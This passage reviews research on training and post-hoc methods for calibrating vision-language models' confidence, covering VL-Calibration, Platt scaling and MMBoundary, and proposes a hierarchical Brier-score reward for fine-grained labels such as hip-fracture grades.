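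Subtypes have an advantage over the facts in these tests because developers often have images with confirmed labels. They can check whether a grade that 16 of 20 samples support is right before training the model to give it. If the grade is wrong but the category is right, they can train the model to give only the category. Checking the labels would also catch a grade that the model gives habitually, even when it is wrong, which agreement between samples can't reveal. Preference training on images is another way to use these labels.

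## Can vision-language models be trained to report doubt about the subtype?

In *Reliability-Prioritized Fine-Grained Generation in Multimodal Large*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) use preference training to teach vision-language models how specific to be. This method shows a model two answers to the same question and makes the better one more likely. Here, the training penalises unreliable specific claims and rewards reliable ones. Their benchmark, GranFact, pairs pictures of several objects with expert-checked labels that range from broad to narrow. It measures whether a model's labels are right and how specific the right ones are. Fan and colleagues report that the training improved fine-grained descriptions while preserving reliability.

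For hip fractures, training would need some pairs of answers that favour "intertrochanteric fracture" over a wrong "31-A1", and others that favour a correct "31-A2" over plain "intertrochanteric fracture". The model would learn to be vague if trained only on the first kind, and to guess if trained only on the second.

Fan and colleagues also argue, from theory and observation, that fine-grained descriptions contain more errors than broad ones. One would expect this in a label tree, because a subtype can't be right unless its category is too.

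*More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026) describes a related reward that penalises errors more heavily if they are hard to check. In one example, a model trained with it recognised a black beanie, while the same model with ordinary training still wrote "black beret".

Like the text-only training on dates and places, these methods change what the model answers but don't show how likely the answer is to be right. Without special training, models give poor confidence estimates for subtypes. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Exploring MLLMs for ultra-fine-grained agricultural classification*, tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and two other models on leaves from closely related varieties of soybean or cotton. The models saw three sample leaves from each of 3 or 10 varieties and had to match new leaves to them. Every option came from the same crop, so the stated confidence concerned only the variety. Average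 accuracy ranged from 34% to 86%, but average confidence stayed between 74% and 91%. With ten cotton varieties, no model got more than 39% right, so all four were overconfident by roughly 35 points or more.

### Separate scores for seeing and reasoning

Many methods that train models to state their confidence use one score per answer and compare it with whether the whole answer was right. Suppose a model answers "intertrochanteric fracture, grade A2" with 90% confidence, and the fracture is an A1. Training lowers the model's confidence, but it would lower it just as much if the hip weren't broken at all, so it doesn't teach the model which part of its answer to doubt.

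Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, raise a similar objection. A model can get a geometry problem wrong because it misread the diagram or because it reasoned badly, and a single score covers both. They therefore train models to write down what they see, then their reasoning, and to give each a confidence from 0 to 10. If $v$ is the visual confidence and $r$ the reasoning confidence, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the overall confidence is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two:

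$$\Phi=\frac{2vr}{v+r}$$

The datasets contain correct answers but no record of whether a model's description of the picture was correct. Xiao and colleagues estimate this from two measurements. They hide random patches covering 80% of the picture and measure how much the model's word probabilities change, $D$. If they hardly change, the description probably didn't come from the picture. They also measure the average entropy of the words, $H$, which is high when the model wavers between alternatives. Visual certainty is then

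$$S=\ln D-\ln H$$

They rescale $S$ to a number $\tilde S$ between 0 and 1 by comparing it with the other descriptions in the same training batch. An average description gets 0.5 whether most of the batch is right or wrong, so $\tilde S$ is a relative score, not a probability of being right.

Leaving out the weights on its terms, the reward for each answer is

$$R=y-(\Phi-y)^2-(v-\tilde S)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The middle term is the Brier score of the overall confidence, and the last term ties the visual confidence to the estimated certainty. When an answer does worse than the model's other attempts at the same question, the training also penalises the least visually certain words in the description up to 10% more.

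Xiao and colleagues tested two sizes of the open model Qwen3-VL on 13 benchmarks, mostly mathematics and other reasoning with pictures:

| | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 51.6% | 0.52 | 42.1 points |
| 4B, best earlier method | 70.4% | 0.69 | 16.7 points |
| 4B, VL-Calibration | 72.7% | 0.76 | 9.8 points |
| 8B, before training | 61.0% | 0.55 | 40.1 points |
| 8B, best earlier method | 73.1% | 0.67 | 17.1 points |
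| 8B, VL-Calibration | 76.1% | 0.76 | 7.1 points |

Much of the improvement over the untrained models may come from better answers. The 4B model's accuracy rose by 21 points, which would have narrowed the gap between its confidence and accuracy by about that much even if its confidence had stayed the same. The comparison with the best earlier method is fairer because the accuracies are close, and VL-Calibration's expected calibration error (ECE) was still 7 to 10 points lower.

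Asking for two scores barely improved calibration by itself. When Xiao and colleagues split the score but kept the old reward, the 4B model's ECE fell only from 16.7 to 16.4 points. The larger improvement came from giving the visual score its own training target. When the picture was missing, the trained model's average confidence fell from 83% to 22%, while the original model's fell only from 93% to 70%.

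However, separating seeing from reasoning does not separate the category from the subtype. Recognising a hip fracture and recognising its grade both depend mostly on seeing, so one visual score would cover both. The entropy is also an average over the whole description, so it can hide doubt about the grade, as length-corrected token confidence can.

The harmonic mean would be wrong for a label tree too. If the confidence in "intertrochanteric" is 0.92 and the confidence in A2 given that category is 0.37, the probability of A2 is their product, 0.34, whereas the harmonic mean is 0.53.

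### Does the score depend on what the model wrote?

A separate subtype score is useful only if it responds to the evidence for the subtype. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, examined whether VL-Calibration's scores respond to the model's own written work. They used mathematics problems with pictures, replaced one part of the written work with a different version and kept the rest. They then compared the probabilities of the eleven possible scores under the two versions, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. They treated confidence as nearly unchanged if the divergence was 0.1 or less. The 4B model's confidence was nearly unchanged in this share of cases, with ranges across four benchmarks:

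| Part replaced | Before calibration training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the picture | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

For the 8B model, the figure for descriptions rose much less, from 64–73% to 70–79%.

Part of the rise may come from how Yang and colleagues measured the change. The original model gives one score, but the trained model gives two, and they averaged the two scores' divergences. If a new description shifts the visual score by 0.18 and doesn't change the reasoning score, as it arguably shouldn't, the average is 0.09, which counts as nearly unchanged.

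Replacing one good description with another shouldn't change a model's confidence, so Yang and colleagues also planted errors, such as a wrong count or colour, in the descriptions, reasoning and answers. Averaged across all three, a planted error lowered the 4B model's confidence by only 5.9 points before calibration training and 5.3 points after. The 8B model's confidence fell by 8.4 points before training and 6.5 after. Errors in the picture descriptions had the least effect.

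Before calibration training, hiding the written work completely lowered average confidence by 4 points in the smaller model and 8 in the larger one. After training, hiding it raised confidence by 1 to 2 points. The trained 4B model wrote phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck" in 57% of its answers, but its confidence didn't systematically fall after them.

The scores are still somewhat useful despite these results. On the same benchmarks, the trained models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of about 0.77. A model may be able to judge how hard a problem is from the picture and the question, without using what it wrote.

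But judging difficulty is not enough for subtypes, because a model that gives every grade the same confidence can be calibrated without showing which grades are wrong. Yang and colleagues didn't test subtypes or propose a training method that solves the problem, but their results show that a low ECE is weak evidence that a subtype score reflects the particular image.

### Rescaling corrects the level but not the order

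An approach that takes less compute is to leave the model unchanged and correct its confidence afterwards. Byun, Park and colleagues tested this on questions about medical images in *Hallucination-Aware Calibration for Vision-Language Models*. Larger models were not better calibrated. Between the 2B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL, accuracy rose from 56% to 65%, but average confidence rose about as much, from 86% to 95%. None of the prompts they tried consistently improved calibration.

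Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that maps stated confidence to the chance of being right. On open-ended questions, it cut the calibration error of InternVL3-8B's stated confidence from 35.2 to 10.2 points, as measured by a close variant of ECE. AUROC stayed at 0.614 because the curve lowers high scores without changing their order.

Changing the order takes extra information. Byun and colleagues add a hallucination score, $h$, which compares the model's answers to the original picture with its answers to a slightly altered copy. The corrected confidence is

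$$s=\sigma(ac+bh+d)$$

where $c$ is the stated confidence and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant $a$ can't be negative and $b$ can't be positive, so a higher hallucination score can only lower the result. This raised AUROC from 0.614 to 0.742 and cut the calibration error slightly further, to 8.7 points.

In their example, three answers each had a stated confidence of 95%. The correction lowered the two right answers to 77% and 68%, and the wrong one to 36%. But another wrong answer, with a stated confidence of 100%, still ranked highest after the correction, at 79%.

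*Instinct vs. Reflection* combines stated confidence with token probabilities, a measure of how well the two agree, and two measures of how spread out the token probabilities are. For InternVL3.5-8B on MMMU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions with pictures, ECE improved from 41.9 points with stated confidence to 2.4 with the combined score, but AUROC worsened from 0.70 to 0.60. One step in the method shifts all the scores so that their average matches the model's accuracy, which can greatly improve calibration without helping to identify errors.

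Neither method treats the category and the subtype separately. If a model's confidence is always 90%, but it gets 90% of categories and only 40% of subtypes right, a curve fitted to equal numbers of both would lower every 90% to 65%, which is too low for categories and too high for subtypes. Developers would need to fit a separate curve to the subtypes, using cases where the category was right.

### A probability for each level

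He, Polisetty and colleagues (2025), in *MMBoundary*, train a model to rate each sentence it writes. They first estimate the model's confidence in a sentence from its token probabilities and from how well the sentence matches the picture. They then train the model to add a phrase at one of five levels, from uncertainty to complete certainty. A second stage of training rewards each sentence with

$$1-2(y-c)^2$$

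where $y$ is 1 if the sentence agrees with a reference explanation and 0 if it doesn't, and $c$ is the confidence that the phrase expresses. On A-OKVQA, a set of everyday questions about pictures, the calibration error per sentence was 30.4 points, compared with 38.4 for the next best method. That is still a large error. But if "the hip is broken" and "the grade is A2" are separate sentences, each gets its own rating, although nothing prevents the grade from getting the higher one.

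These methods suggest a design for subtypes, which is a proposal and not an established method. The model would name a label at each level of the tree and state how likely that label is if the one above it is right. A program would multiply the numbers down the tree. For the X-ray with 0.34 on A2, the model would state 0.99, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.37, and the user would see:

- hip fracture: 99%
- extracapsular: 96%
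- intertrochanteric: 92%
- grade 31-A2: 34%

No factor can be more than 1, so the probability never rises from a category to its subtype. A reply cannot have 90% on "hip fracture" and 95% on "31-A2".

Training would use images with confirmed labels at every level. If $p_k$ is the probability shown for level $k$, and $y_k$ is 1 when that label is right and 0 when it is wrong, the reward could be

$$R=\sum_k\left[y_k-(p_k-y_k)^2\right]$$

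The squared gap is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, so the model earns the most on average when it states the true probability. If A2 has a 34% chance of being right, stating 34% earns 0.12 on average at that level, and stating 90% earns −0.20.

The $y_k$ at the start is also necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model could get the top score by naming a grade that is certainly wrong and giving it 0%. With $y_k$ included, a label given an accurate probability scores $p_k^2$ on average, so likelier labels score higher. Because some branches have more levels than others, the levels would need weights to keep the model from favouring the longer branches.

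Because $p_k^2$ is never negative, the model would lose nothing by always naming a grade, as long as it gave a low probability when the grade was doubtful. Software could then hide any grade whose probability is below a threshold that the surgeon chooses. The model would only have to learn how likely each label is, not when to leave out the grade.

The reward is also higher when a model can tell clear images from unclear ones. Suppose 40% of its grades are right. Stating 40% for each would earn 0.16 on average. If the model can identify one half of the grades as 70% likely to be right and the other half as 10% likely, stating those numbers earns 0.25. It is uncertain whether a model would learn to do this from X-rays, because the scores in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* responded so little to errors. As a check, developers could hide most of the X-ray, as Xiao and colleagues do during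 training. If the grade and its probability stay the same, they don't come from the image.
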